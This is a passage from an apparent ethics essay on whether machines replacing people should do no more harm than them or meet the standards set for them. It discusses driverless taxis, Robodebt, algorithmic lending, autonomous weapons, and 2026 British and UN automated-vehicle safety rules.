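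The result depends on how one divides people into groups. If each person is a group, almost any replacement fails, because it will leave somebody worse off, such as a person living on the corner where the driverless taxis wait. Putting everyone in one group can hide harm to pedestrians in the total. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) raises the worry that a policy may fall disproportionately on identifiable groups, and notes that a "group" might be just one individual. It seems reasonable to separate groups when they differ in how much they benefit or in how well they can protect themselves. That would separate pedestrians from passengers, and perhaps one neighbourhood from another. In *Redefining Safety*, Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. It is also one of the busiest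 places in the country for emergency services, so the figure doesn't show that the robotaxis behaved worse there, but residents might reasonably ask for a separate count.

### Fewer victims and different victims

Suppose the mileage stays at 100 million, and the city has to choose between human drivers and the machines. The machines would spare 40 occupants but injure 5 more pedestrians. Does sparing the occupants justify using the machines?

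The machines would injure different people even if they made every group safer. A human driver hits someone because he is tired, while a machine might hit someone because she is carrying a large umbrella. If it were always wrong to replace some victims with others, no replacement could be acceptable. So the objection must be to raising a group's risk, not to changing which people get hurt.

One argument for the machines is that 65 injuries are better than 100. Another is that most pedestrians are also passengers. If machines take over all the driving in the city, a resident who walks and rides an average amount gains eight times as much safety in cars as she loses on foot. Someone who walks an average amount is safer overall if she rides more than an eighth as much as the average resident. For most people, then, the change could be part of a system of risk-taking that works to their advantage,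 which is what Hansson asks for.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving used similar reasoning about unavoidable crashes. It thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable if this reduced every road user's risk equally. Even the eventual victims would have had an interest in the programming before anyone knew who they would be. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. The machines in the example don't meet the commission's condition, because some people hardly ever ride. A woman who walks to work because she can't afford taxis faces a higher risk and gets no benefit in return.

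One way to judge the machines is to ask whether people would agree to them without knowing which group they would be in. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that they would have an equal chance of being anyone, so they would choose the option with the best average result, which here means the machines. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. If the three groups were the same size, his rule would also favour the machines, because the worst position would improve from 60 injuries among occupants to 35 among pedestrians. But *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) quotes an earlier principle from Rawls, that inequalities should work out for everyone's advantage, and the machines do not meet it. The woman who walks to work also knows which group she is in, and Hansson doubts that such thought experiments help much with real risks.

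People can also judge a policy by what it does to those who end up hurt. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends this as a serious option for contractualists, philosophers who think a policy must be justifiable to each person. On this view, having had a good chance of avoiding injury is little comfort to a pedestrian who has lost a leg. The paper acknowledges that judging policies this way seems to prohibit many valuable activities, since almost anything done on a large scale eventually injures someone badly.

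The case against automated vehicles rests on the idea that pedestrians should not be harmed to make other people safer. Hutler and colleagues hold that non-maleficence forbids harming one person even to protect many others, so a doctor may not kill one patient to save five. The German commission's ninth rule is that people who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics*, Koopman and Widen quote the engineer Noah Goodall, who thinks that people may not accept automated cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They also imagine that automated vehicles halve road deaths, but that every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Parents would be unlikely to regard this as a success.

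However, whether a rise in pedestrian injuries is a sacrifice in this sense depends on its cause. If the company chose gentle braking to protect its passengers' necks, knowing that the cars would then hit more pedestrians, it sacrificed the pedestrians' safety for the passengers'. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* gives a similar example, in which a car moves away from a large truck and closer to a small car because a crash with the small car would be less severe. The move improves overall safety but transfers risk from one party to another without anyone's consent. But if the cars hit more pedestrians because they are worse than people at seeing dark clothing, the passengers' safety doesn't depend on those injuries, and the company may be able to correct the fault without making anyone less safe.

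So the company should first have to show that it can't bring pedestrian injuries back down to 30. If slower driving on busy streets would do it and add only a few minutes per trip, the pedestrians have a good complaint. If the only options are 100 injuries and 65, I think the numbers matter more, since refusing the machines leaves 40 more occupants injured to spare 5 pedestrians. Endörfer argues that compensation is important when a highly beneficial activity harms some people and banning it would mean a large loss. Compensation wouldn't undo the injuries, but it would give some of the benefit to the people harmed.

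### Why compare with the present

All of this takes human driving as the baseline, though which human drivers to use is a further question. The choice of baseline affects what counts as harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives the example of an autonomous car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car on a highway. This injures its passenger, Bob, but hitting the other car would have injured both drivers much more severely. The car harmed Bob compared with an uneventful journey, but benefited him compared with the crash it avoided.

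*Quantifying Harm* makes the same point with Billy, a healthy man whose organs could save several patients. If we measure harm from everyone's current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him, and leaving him alone harms nobody. If we measure it from a state in which the patients get the organs they need, leaving Billy alone harms every patient. Most people prefer the first description, which is some evidence that they treat the present as the normal starting point.

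One reason to compare a replacement with the present is that people have arranged their lives around existing risks. Parents know roughly how drivers behave at the crossing outside the school, and they have decided whether their children may walk there alone. A company that changes those risks upsets plans that people made in good faith. Existing risks are also easier to measure than those of an ideal transport system that nobody has built.

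But the standard treats existing harm as acceptable, even when that harm is enormous. Tasioulas, in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate of more than a million road deaths a year worldwide, and machines could meet the standard without reducing that number. The standard also protects the existing distribution of risk, however unfair. If drivers have always been careless around cyclists, an equally careless machine raises nobody's risk. The European Commission report goes further than the no-more-harm standard and suggests that automated vehicles should change their behaviour to correct existing inequalities in risk.

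These objections show that doing no more harm than the present system is only a minimum requirement. It can still be the right minimum, because a machine that made an unjust situation worse would be harder to defend than one that left it alone.

Another difficulty is that the baseline changes with each replacement. Once machines have replaced the human drivers in the example, their successors must cause no more than 65 injuries, instead of 100. A rule like GAMAB therefore becomes stricter about total injuries with each improvement, but it can become looser about injuries to pedestrians. If the city lets the machines injure 35 pedestrians because so many occupants benefit, 35 becomes the new baseline, and the next company's machines can injure 35 without counting as raising anyone's risk. A city that allows such an exception should therefore keep the old figure of 30 on record and require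 companies to return to it.

The harm that would have occurred without the machines is also a better baseline than last year's figures. If ordinary cars are getting safer every year, a machine that only matches last year's human drivers may leave people worse off than they would have been without it.

### Lost jobs and skills

The taxi company's cars have injured people, but they have also put its drivers out of work. Should the standard count that as harm?

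Engineering standards disagree about what counts as harm even in simpler cases. *Redefining Safety*, by Koopman and Widen, compares two vehicle standards. ISO 26262, which covers electronic faults in road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people. UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles, also counts other losses, such as damage to property and the environment and the deaths of animals. Emergency services in San Francisco reported dozens of times when robotaxis got in their way. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured a person, but a stationary robotaxi that blocks a fire engine endangers anyone in the burning house. A count of harm should include such indirect physical risks.

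Unemployment can damage a person's health, income and self-respect, so it is a harm in the ordinary sense. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists economic exclusion, psychological harm, discrimination and invasions of privacy among the non-physical hazards that people should consider before using such a system. It leaves open how much of each is tolerable. The best argument for counting lost jobs is that the drivers are among the people most affected by the replacement, and they didn't choose it either. Excluding them because the harm isn't physical seems arbitrary.

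The strongest objection to including jobs is that it would make the standard almost impossible to meet. A machine that replaces a person usually takes that person's job, so nearly every replacement would do harm even if it drove safely. The company would then have to weigh jobs against injuries, and there is no obvious number of lost taxi jobs that is as bad as a broken leg. *Quantifying Harm* discusses a similar problem. If we simply add up harms, some number of moderate headaches must be worse than one premature death, which many people find hard to accept.

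Tasioulas uses the legal distinction between a loss (*damnum*) and a wrong (*injuria*). A person can suffer a loss without anyone having wronged him. If a rival company with better human drivers had taken all the taxi company's customers, the old drivers would have lost their jobs too, but few people would say that the rival had wronged them. Losing a job to a machine seems similar. The man behind the van, however, has a claim against anyone who carelessly breaks his leg, whether a person or a machine was driving.

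This is a reason to keep jobs out of the count of injuries, but not to ignore them. The drivers may have a claim to retraining, redundancy pay or a share of the savings, and a city can make these a condition of the company's licence. The German commission mentioned lifts as a precedent. Electronic lifts put operators out of work and at first made passengers afraid of breakdowns, but lifts are now among the safest forms of transport. The precedent shows that people can come to trust a machine that once frightened them, but what anyone owed the lift operators is a separate question.

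Lost skills are partly a physical safety problem. The commission worried that people would lose abilities that need constant practice, such as driving and surgery, and would then be unable to act without the machines. Suppose a software failure stops every driverless taxi in the city on the night of a flood, and the few residents who still have licences haven't driven for ten years. Nobody has a general duty to keep other people good at driving, but any injuries that follow are a consequence of the replacement, and a company that counted only collisions would miss them.

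## The argument that a substitute for a person should meet the standards set for that person's decisions

A company could meet the no-more-harm standard without knowing why its machines act as they do, as long as they injured few enough people. The human-parity standard holds the machines to requirements like those that applied to the people who used to do the same jobs. For example, a bus driver must stop at a red light even when the road is empty, and a loan officer must not turn people down because of their race, however profitable her loans are.

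### What a bank's algorithm inherits

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky give a well-known version of this argument. They imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it hides applicants' race from the algorithm. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who once lived in poor districts.

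Bostrom and Yudkowsky see nothing morally new in designing a robot arm that doesn't crush people, which they compare to designing a flame-retardant sofa. But when an algorithm takes over mental work with a social side, they write, it "inherits the social requirements". They list six, without claiming that the list is complete:

- Responsibility: people can find somebody who answers for the decision. Officials already hide behind procedures, and a computer may be an even better hiding place. Letting an official override the computer may not help, because he will get the blame if he does so and turns out to be wrong.
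- Transparency: people can inspect how the algorithm reaches its decisions.
- Auditability: an outsider can check whether it decided properly, like the auditor with the decision tree.
- Incorruptibility: nobody can manipulate it. A machine that scans luggage must not overlook a pistol because someone has packed a cleverly shaped object beside it.
- Predictability: the people it governs can tell what it will do. Judges follow precedent partly so that people can write contracts knowing how courts will enforce them.
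- A tendency not to make innocent victims "scream with helpless frustration", as a good applicant might if every bank turned her down and nobody could find out why.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky assert more than argue that algorithms inherit the requirements set for the people they replace, but an argument is easy to supply. Loan officers must not take bribes because bribery would be unfair to honest applicants, who need the same protection when software makes the decision. Other rules exist only because of human weaknesses. Lorry drivers have to rest after a certain number of hours because people get tired, which is no reason to make software rest. So a replacement should inherit a requirement when the reason for it still applies.

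Driving is also social. A pedestrian at a crossing judges whether a driver has seen her by whether the car is slowing down. If the taxi company's cars brake safely but much later than people do, she can't tell whether a car has detected her, and she has a reason to complain even if no car ever touches her.

### Showing that a computer is competent

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) thought that before people let a computer decide anything important, they should always ask what it is competent to do and how anyone has demonstrated this. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff. In the example, somebody else made that decision, and the computer only worked out which 20 percent of the employees had the least seniority, a sorting task it was competent to do.

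According to Moor, the right kind of evidence depends on the decision. When someone bets on horses, every decision is clearly right or wrong, so a good record is enough, even if he can't say how he picks winners. But nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, so we have to look at her justifications. Moor's example of a computer that could give justifications was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules and could explain how it had used them. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases, but its record could never be completely clear because the experts disagreed about some treatments.

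Moor's distinction helps explain why good outcomes are sometimes not enough. Whether a taxi stopped in time is fairly clear, but nobody can tell whether four years in prison was a better sentence than five without considering the reasons for it. If a machine sentenced people without giving reasons, there would be no way to show that it was competent.

Moor did not think people must always be able to overrule a computer. He saw a persuasive argument for not letting people take over the driving if computers drove much more safely and accidents soared whenever people took over. According to an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguishes between overriding a computer case by case and reviewing its performance periodically. Similarly, a patient may follow her doctor's advice every day and still change doctors if she gets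 no better.

The only decisions Moor would always deny to computers are those about our basic goals and values, and which of them matter most. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that we can't keep these decisions from computers, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. The braking threshold supports her, since any threshold weighs a passenger's neck against a pedestrian's leg, even though nobody specified that the taxi's software should do so. The best the company can do is find out what weights its software applies and have people decide whether to accept them.

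### The same law for people and machines

Two proposals would write a version of the human-parity standard into law. Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) argues that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. Cambridge University Press' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that laws written with people in mind often favour people or AI by accident. For example, a business may automate a job to save tax even though people would do it better.

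Accident law may be biased in the opposite direction. A review of *The Reasonable Robot* in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* describes a choice between judging an AI system's driving by the standard of a reasonable person and treating the system as a defective product. The second approach would lead to higher and less flexible awards against the system. If machines drive more safely than people, a law that makes them more expensive to use could lead to more deaths.

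Bostrom and Yudkowsky want people and machines treated alike to protect the applicant, whereas Abbott wants to stop the law from discouraging whichever does the job better. His principle therefore sets a maximum standard as well as a minimum, so a company would not have to pay for an accident if a human driver in the same position wouldn't. Abbott has also argued that once machines are clearly safer, courts should judge human drivers by what a machine would have done.

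Applying the same standard to people and machines is less attractive where they differ in a way that matters. Every car in a fleet follows the same rule, so it seems reasonable to demand more checks on that rule than on any one driver.

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman make the narrower suggestion that American legislatures create a legal category of "computer driver". The computer driver would be a legal fiction, and the manufacturer would have to pay for its negligent driving. They define negligence as failing to take the care that someone of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. Koopman adds in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that the comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one.

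This would make the claim simpler for the man with the broken leg. His lawyer could argue that any reasonable driver would have slowed down beside the van, and would not have to pay experts to look for a defect in a neural network. The company could reply, as a human driver could, that the man had been careless too, and the court could reduce his compensation. Koopman would keep product liability for its more usual role rather than rely on it for everyday crashes. In the European Union, the man might do better to claim for a defective product, because liability for defective software is strict there and he would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

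Koopman and Widen also give an example in which a good safety record does not seem to be enough. Suppose automated vehicles reduce pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolls through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone this way could not defend himself by listing the stop signs he had obeyed, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to.

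### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows what can happen when officials automate a decision and drop the checks that used to go with it. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with the tax office's records of their annual pay. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply evidence to explain the difference, the system spread the pay evenly over the period it was supposed to cover, which was often the whole year.

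Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit, correctly reporting that she now has no income. She has earned A$26,000 over the year, so averaging attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850. The annual figure is correct, but she owes nothing because her benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight.

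According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a compliance officer used to look into the mismatch in such cases, and could ask the employer for payroll records if the person had none. Robodebt removed most of this work. The person now had to find payslips that might be several years old, and if she couldn't, or never saw the letter, the system used the average. The first letters didn't give the telephone number of the scheme's helpline.

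Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averages was inconsistent with the law, but the government went ahead with the scheme. It wrongly claimed around A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In November 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it later agreed to refund the money. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and it called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

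Robodebt did a great deal of harm, but the harm took years to establish. During those years the no-more-harm standard was not enough to condemn the system, and the government could point to the number of debts it had raised. Anyone who had asked Moor's two questions at the start would have learned that the system could divide a number by 26, but that nobody had shown it could work out what people owed.

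Some people who received letters presumably did owe money. If a man had been overpaid A$5,850 and the average happened to give that figure, the outcome would be correct, but the government would still have made him disprove a debt it had never established. He would have a complaint about the decision process, although a smaller one than the woman who owed nothing has.

Robodebt also shows that a system can have some of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's properties and lack others. Nobody could bribe the formula, and anyone who knew it could predict the result. But few of the people affected knew the formula, and many struggled to reach someone who would take responsibility for it.

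### Machines that work differently

One objection to the human-parity standard is that machines may do better because they don't decide as people do, so a standard that required them to think like people would rule out some of the best ones. Moor thought that if a computer ever exceeded human competence, it would very likely decide on a different basis. He describes a draughts program that evaluated positions with a polynomial, which no human player does, and beat a champion.

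The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that computers should not act as judges or psychiatrists, because they would always decide on grounds that no human should accept, even when their decisions were correct. Moor replied that Weizenbaum was confusing being an outsider with being incompetent. A foreign doctor may treat people in a remote community better than any of them could, and a computer can be good at treating infections even though it has never had one.

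Moor's reply is convincing for most jobs, because the standards people set for each other rarely specify how to think. A hospital expects its radiologists to find tumours and record what they saw, but it has no rules about how their brains should process the images, so a machine can meet the same expectations by other means.

But some standards restrict the grounds for a decision. A loan officer must not use race even if it would help her predict who will default, so the bank can't defend an algorithm that uses race by saying that it works differently from her. Tasioulas points out that removing race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because seemingly innocent information may correlate with race.

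Tasioulas also thinks that not every machine has to be as good as a person. A cleaning robot may be good enough even if it cleans slightly worse than people do, but a machine that drives cars or sentences criminals should do so at least as well as a person. Where children have no teacher, a mediocre robot tutor may be well worth having. The tutor replaces nobody, so the argument that a machine should match the person it replaces hardly applies.

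### Whether machines inherit excuses

People who fail to meet a standard can have an excuse, such as panic. If a driverless taxi should meet the standards set for a human driver, it might seem that the company should be allowed the driver's excuses as well.

But the standard is that drivers must not hit cyclists, whereas an excuse explains why it would be unfair to blame a particular driver for failing to meet it. Engineers who planned the car's response in advance can't plead panic, but they may have excuses of their own, for example if a falling branch had smashed a sensor a moment earlier.

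The law sometimes holds human drivers liable even when they don't deserve blame. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* describes how courts throughout the common-law world stretched the requirement of fault in motor accidents. In 1971, for example, an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, although nobody could blame her for being a beginner. A law reform commission in New South Wales wrote in 1984 that the requirement had lost much of its original meaning. A company that has to pay for its car's mistakes without deserving blame is therefore in the same position as some human drivers.

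Reaction times are a harder case, because courts allow for them when deciding what a reasonable driver would have done. Suppose a careful person needs a second and a half to brake and the taxi needs a fifth of a second. If the taxi waits a second and a half before braking and hits someone, it has matched the careful driver. But courts make this allowance only because people can't react faster, and the taxi can. The company should have to use the taxi's faster reactions, so the human standard is again only a minimum.

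### Explanations and double standards

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues raised the concern that demanding explanations from machines may hold them to a higher standard than people. Nobody can look inside a judge's brain, and people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards without realising it. Zerilli and his colleagues think we should ask machines for the kind of explanation we accept from each other, in terms of goals and beliefs, and shouldn't generally insist on knowing their inner workings.

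Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified, including for automated transport. Their view has some merit. If a human driver says he missed a stop sign because the sun was in his eyes, we understand from our own experience. If a car misses a stop sign because of a small sticker on the sign, saying that the car didn't see it explains very little. An engineer would need to know how the sticker affected the network to prevent another failure or tell which other signs were at risk.

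Scale is another reason for a double standard. A hidden quirk in one judge affects only the people who come before her, and they can appeal to another judge. If every court used the same program, a hidden quirk in it would affect everyone who went to court, and an appeal might go back to the same program.

Robodebt is a simpler case, because an ordinary explanation would have been enough. Saying that the system "believed" the woman had earned A$1,000 a fortnight would be accurate but no help to her. If a compliance officer had told her she earned that much, she would have asked why he thought so, and he would have had to admit that he had divided her annual pay by 26. She was entitled to the same answer from the government when a machine did the calculation, and asking for it holds the machine to the same standard as the officer.

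People affected by a decision often need someone to argue with as much as they need an explanation. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that an applicant who gets an intelligible explanation from a computer still can't challenge the computer directly, and may not know whom to approach instead. An organisation can solve this by appointing someone with the power to change the decision, even if it understands its neural network no better than before.

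### Decisions that may need a person

Some philosophers think a machine could meet every requirement discussed so far and still be unfit for certain jobs, because it can't act for reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued for this in 2015. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. When his country fights a just war against them, he enlists, obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. Purves and his colleagues think something is still wrong with sending him, because he kills for the wrong reasons. A machine doesn't kill for the right reasons either, because it has no reasons.

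The racist hates the people he kills and a machine doesn't, so a closer comparison would be a soldier who felt nothing about killing and followed the rules only because somebody had told him to. Many people would prefer not to send him either, but their objection would probably be weaker, and they might drop it if he made far fewer mistakes than anyone else.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan describe Moor's related distinction between acting according to ethics and acting from ethics. A cash machine that dispenses the right amount acts as an honest person would, but not from honesty. Formosa and Ryan think a machine could represent ethical rules explicitly and apply them to new situations without being conscious. It is doubtful that this would count as acting for a reason in Purves and his colleagues' sense, since their racist soldier can represent the rules perfectly well.

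For many jobs, it doesn't matter whether a person makes the decision. The man behind the van wants the taxi to stop, and he would be no better off if it stopped out of concern for him. Tasioulas thinks the absence of a person may matter little or not at all in diagnosing cancer but does matter in sentencing criminals. A judge can usually choose from a range of reasonable sentences, and she may choose a lenient one out of mercy. Tasioulas considers this mercy a kind of gift from one person to another, which a robot can't give. H.S. Thompson, cited in the early Stanford Encyclopedia entry, similarly objected to computerised judges because they would lack compassion and couldn't take responsibility for their decisions.

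*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that the problem with computers' decisions is that they are different in nature from people's, not that they will be worse. They differ because a computer can't understand the full weight of moral reasons. For example, it says, we know torture is wrong partly because we have felt pain.

One reply is that designers do act for reasons, and the machine carries out what they decided. This reply works fairly well for the taxi, since a braking policy should treat everyone alike. It works less well for a job applicant or a defendant, who wants somebody to consider his own case. Tasioulas suggests partial remedies, such as having people read a random sample of job applications or letting a human judge override the machine. Reading a sample would help the employer notice mistakes, but the remaining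 applicants would still have nobody to consider their cases.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa focuses on the choice of which tasks to automate. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he argues that if a task requires moral agency when people do it, anyone who automates it also delegates a moral role, even if they didn't mean to. So the time to object is before the task is automated, while people can still keep it.

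### Robots and the laws of war

Weapons are the hardest case for the human-parity standard, because soldiers have demanding rules and sometimes break them seriously. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. He reasoned that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of its target, and that it doesn't panic or avenge a dead friend. Arkin cited a 2006 survey of American forces in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

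Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the rules of war and blocks any that break them. Formosa and Ryan mention another component, the "ethical adaptor", which can make the rules more restrictive in response to the results of the robot's actions. The military ethicist George Lucas named a test after Arkin, which a robot passes if it can be shown to comply with the legal and moral constraints at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. Arkin did not claim that robots could already do this, and supported a moratorium on using them until they could.

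Some critics doubt that robots will meet these standards. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has argued that telling a fighter from a civilian often requires understanding what people intend, which sensors don't reveal. This objection concerns a limit on robots' capability, which better machines could overcome.

Other critics reject the comparison itself. Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing someone in war, like convicting someone of a crime, requires a human being to judge whether it is justified. A program that reached the correct verdict more often than juries would still not give the defendant a trial. Tasioulas cites a UNESCO report that describes leaving the decision to kill to a machine as an affront to human dignity. Sparrow's worry about blame would remain even if the machine never made a mistake.

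Arkin's supporters can reply that a civilian who survives because a robot held its fire has gained something more important than dignity. If robots saved many civilians, that would be a strong reason to use them, and anyone who objected on grounds of dignity would have to justify the objection to the families of the civilians robots could have saved.

But the Arkin test may set the wrong standard even for people who care only about saving civilians. The laws of war forbid soldiers to target civilians deliberately, and they don't excuse a soldier because others are worse. A robot that committed half as many war crimes as the average soldier would pass the test if we compare it with what soldiers actually do, but it would fail the human-parity standard, which requires it to meet the rules set for soldiers.

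An army also has a third option, which is to put Arkin's governor on a weapon that a soldier controls, so that the software could block an unlawful shot but never fire one. This would restrain an angry soldier and still leave a person to decide whether to kill. If it worked, robots that fire by themselves would have to outperform soldiers with the same software, rather than the frightened and exhausted troops in Arkin's survey.

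## Choosing the human baseline and measuring a machine against it

A robot may do less harm than frightened and exhausted soldiers but more harm than rested ones. Driverless cars raise the same problem. Some human drivers are sober and attentive, while others are drunk or looking at their phones, so whether a driverless car is as safe as "a human driver" depends on which of these drivers it has to match.

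### Three possible baselines

The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on legal reform, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. They asked the public about three safety standards, which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists in a consultation on new British rules. A self-driving car could be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
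- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through his own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

The average driver is the easiest baseline to measure, because police records and traffic counts include everybody. But the average includes drunk drivers, so a driverless car could be safer than the average and still be more dangerous than a sober driver. In that case, a sober person who switched from driving to driverless taxis would be less safe than before.

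British law used the standard of the careful and competent driver long before self-driving cars. A motorist commits careless driving by falling below the standard expected of such a driver, who is never drunk or distracted. The standard describes how someone drives but doesn't specify how often a careful and competent driver crashes.

Read literally, the option based on fault is stricter than anything we ask of the nurse, because a car would fail after a single collision that was its fault. But it is lenient about collisions that other people cause, which wouldn't count even if the car made them more likely. For example, if one of the taxis brakes hard for a plastic bag and a van runs into the back of it, the van's driver will probably get the blame, though he might not have crashed behind an ordinary taxi.

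Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. In their 2022 report, the commissions recommended that the law require a minister to publish a safety standard. Giving this job to a politician makes sense, because crash data can show how much risk a car creates but not how much the public should accept.

### What the rule-makers chose

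In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The draft quoted by the Department for Transport describes that driver as "competent and careful". Manufacturers must also use simulation, test tracks and real roads to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring it after release.

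Official accounts disagree about when the rules take effect, probably because there were two texts. UN News expected them to take effect in roughly a month, while the British government expected early 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that officials sent both a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation to a vote in June. A UN Regulation normally takes effect about six months after the UN notifies the countries concerned, which fits the British date. A Global Technical Regulation goes onto a register once countries have voted for it, and each country must then write it into its own law. So early 2027 is probably the right date for Britain and other countries that apply UN Regulations. The United States does not apply them, so manufacturers there would not be bound until American regulators had adopted their own rules.

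Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with them than without them. A company could meet the first aim and work against the second, for example if its cars drove well but drew people away from buses.

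The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026. It sets the standard at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, which is the lowest level the Act allows. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and that going beyond the UN rules would delay cars that might save lives. The statement was still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

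Most of the draft's ten principles describe how a self-driving car should behave. It should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and act in ways that other people can predict. The department chose this approach partly because members of the public, when asked about careful driving, talked about what drivers do rather than how often they crash. The Dutch vehicle authority similarly defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

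The department expects that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers will also be as safe as such drivers. That inference is reasonable for people but weaker for machines. A learner who drives well for an examiner on a dry morning will probably not drive into a flood, because she knows about water from the rest of her life. But Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because a fault had led some of them into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). An examiner who hadn't thought to test the cars near a flood might have passed them.

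Some people had suggested a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a performance equal to the safest few percent of them. The department gave several reasons for refusing:

- British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
- Risk varies between types of road, and police records of collisions are incomplete, so it is hard to say what number to beat.
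- Collision figures arrive only after cars have been in service, when the government has already had to decide whether to authorise them.

These are good reasons not to make a number the condition for release, but weaker reasons to have no number at all. The government must report every year on how the cars are performing, and a target would give the public something to compare the report with. An earlier Department for Transport call for evidence drew 80 responses, and some respondents proposed assessing the cars in two stages. Regulators would check before release that a company had designed and tested its cars properly, then compare the cars with human drivers as data accumulated. This is practical, but the first pedestrians to encounter the cars would bear the risk that regulators were wrong to infer safety from good behaviour.

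Under the draft, any data about human drivers that a company uses for comparison should come from similar places and circumstances, and should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and following the rules. Cars should also avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group of road users. That wording could still allow some increase, although the department writes elsewhere in the document that overall safety should not come at any group's expense.

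### Finding a crash rate for careful drivers

Excluding drunk and distracted drivers from the baseline can reverse the result. In the imaginary city described earlier, human drivers caused 100 serious injuries in 100 million miles, and machines caused 65. The machines were safer than the average driver. Whether they were also safer than careful drivers depends on what share of the human miles and injuries careful drivers accounted for.

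| Miles driven carefully | Injuries in those miles | Injuries per 100 million miles | Machines, at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 60 | 66.7 | barely pass |
| 90 million | 50 | 55.6 | fail |
| 95 million | 60 | 63.2 | fail |

In the first row, people who drive drunk or distracted account for the other 10 million miles and 40 injuries, which makes them six times as dangerous per mile as careful drivers. The machines would fail if those drivers had caused ten more of the injuries, or if careful drivers had covered 5 million more miles than estimated.

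Police can often tell whether a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. Without that figure, there is no way to calculate separate crash rates for drunk and sober drivers. Waymo gives this as a reason for comparing its cars with all drivers in the area on its safety page. Distraction is even harder to count, because the same person may drive carefully to work and read messages on the way home.

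A company can avoid counting miles by simulating a careful driver. Waymo assesses how well its cars avoid collisions by comparing them with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. This comparison measures less than a crash rate does. If the simulation begins when a child runs into the road, it leaves out much of what makes a careful driver safe, because she would already have slowed down near the school. A company that builds both the car and the simulated driver also has an interest in the result.

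### How many miles are enough

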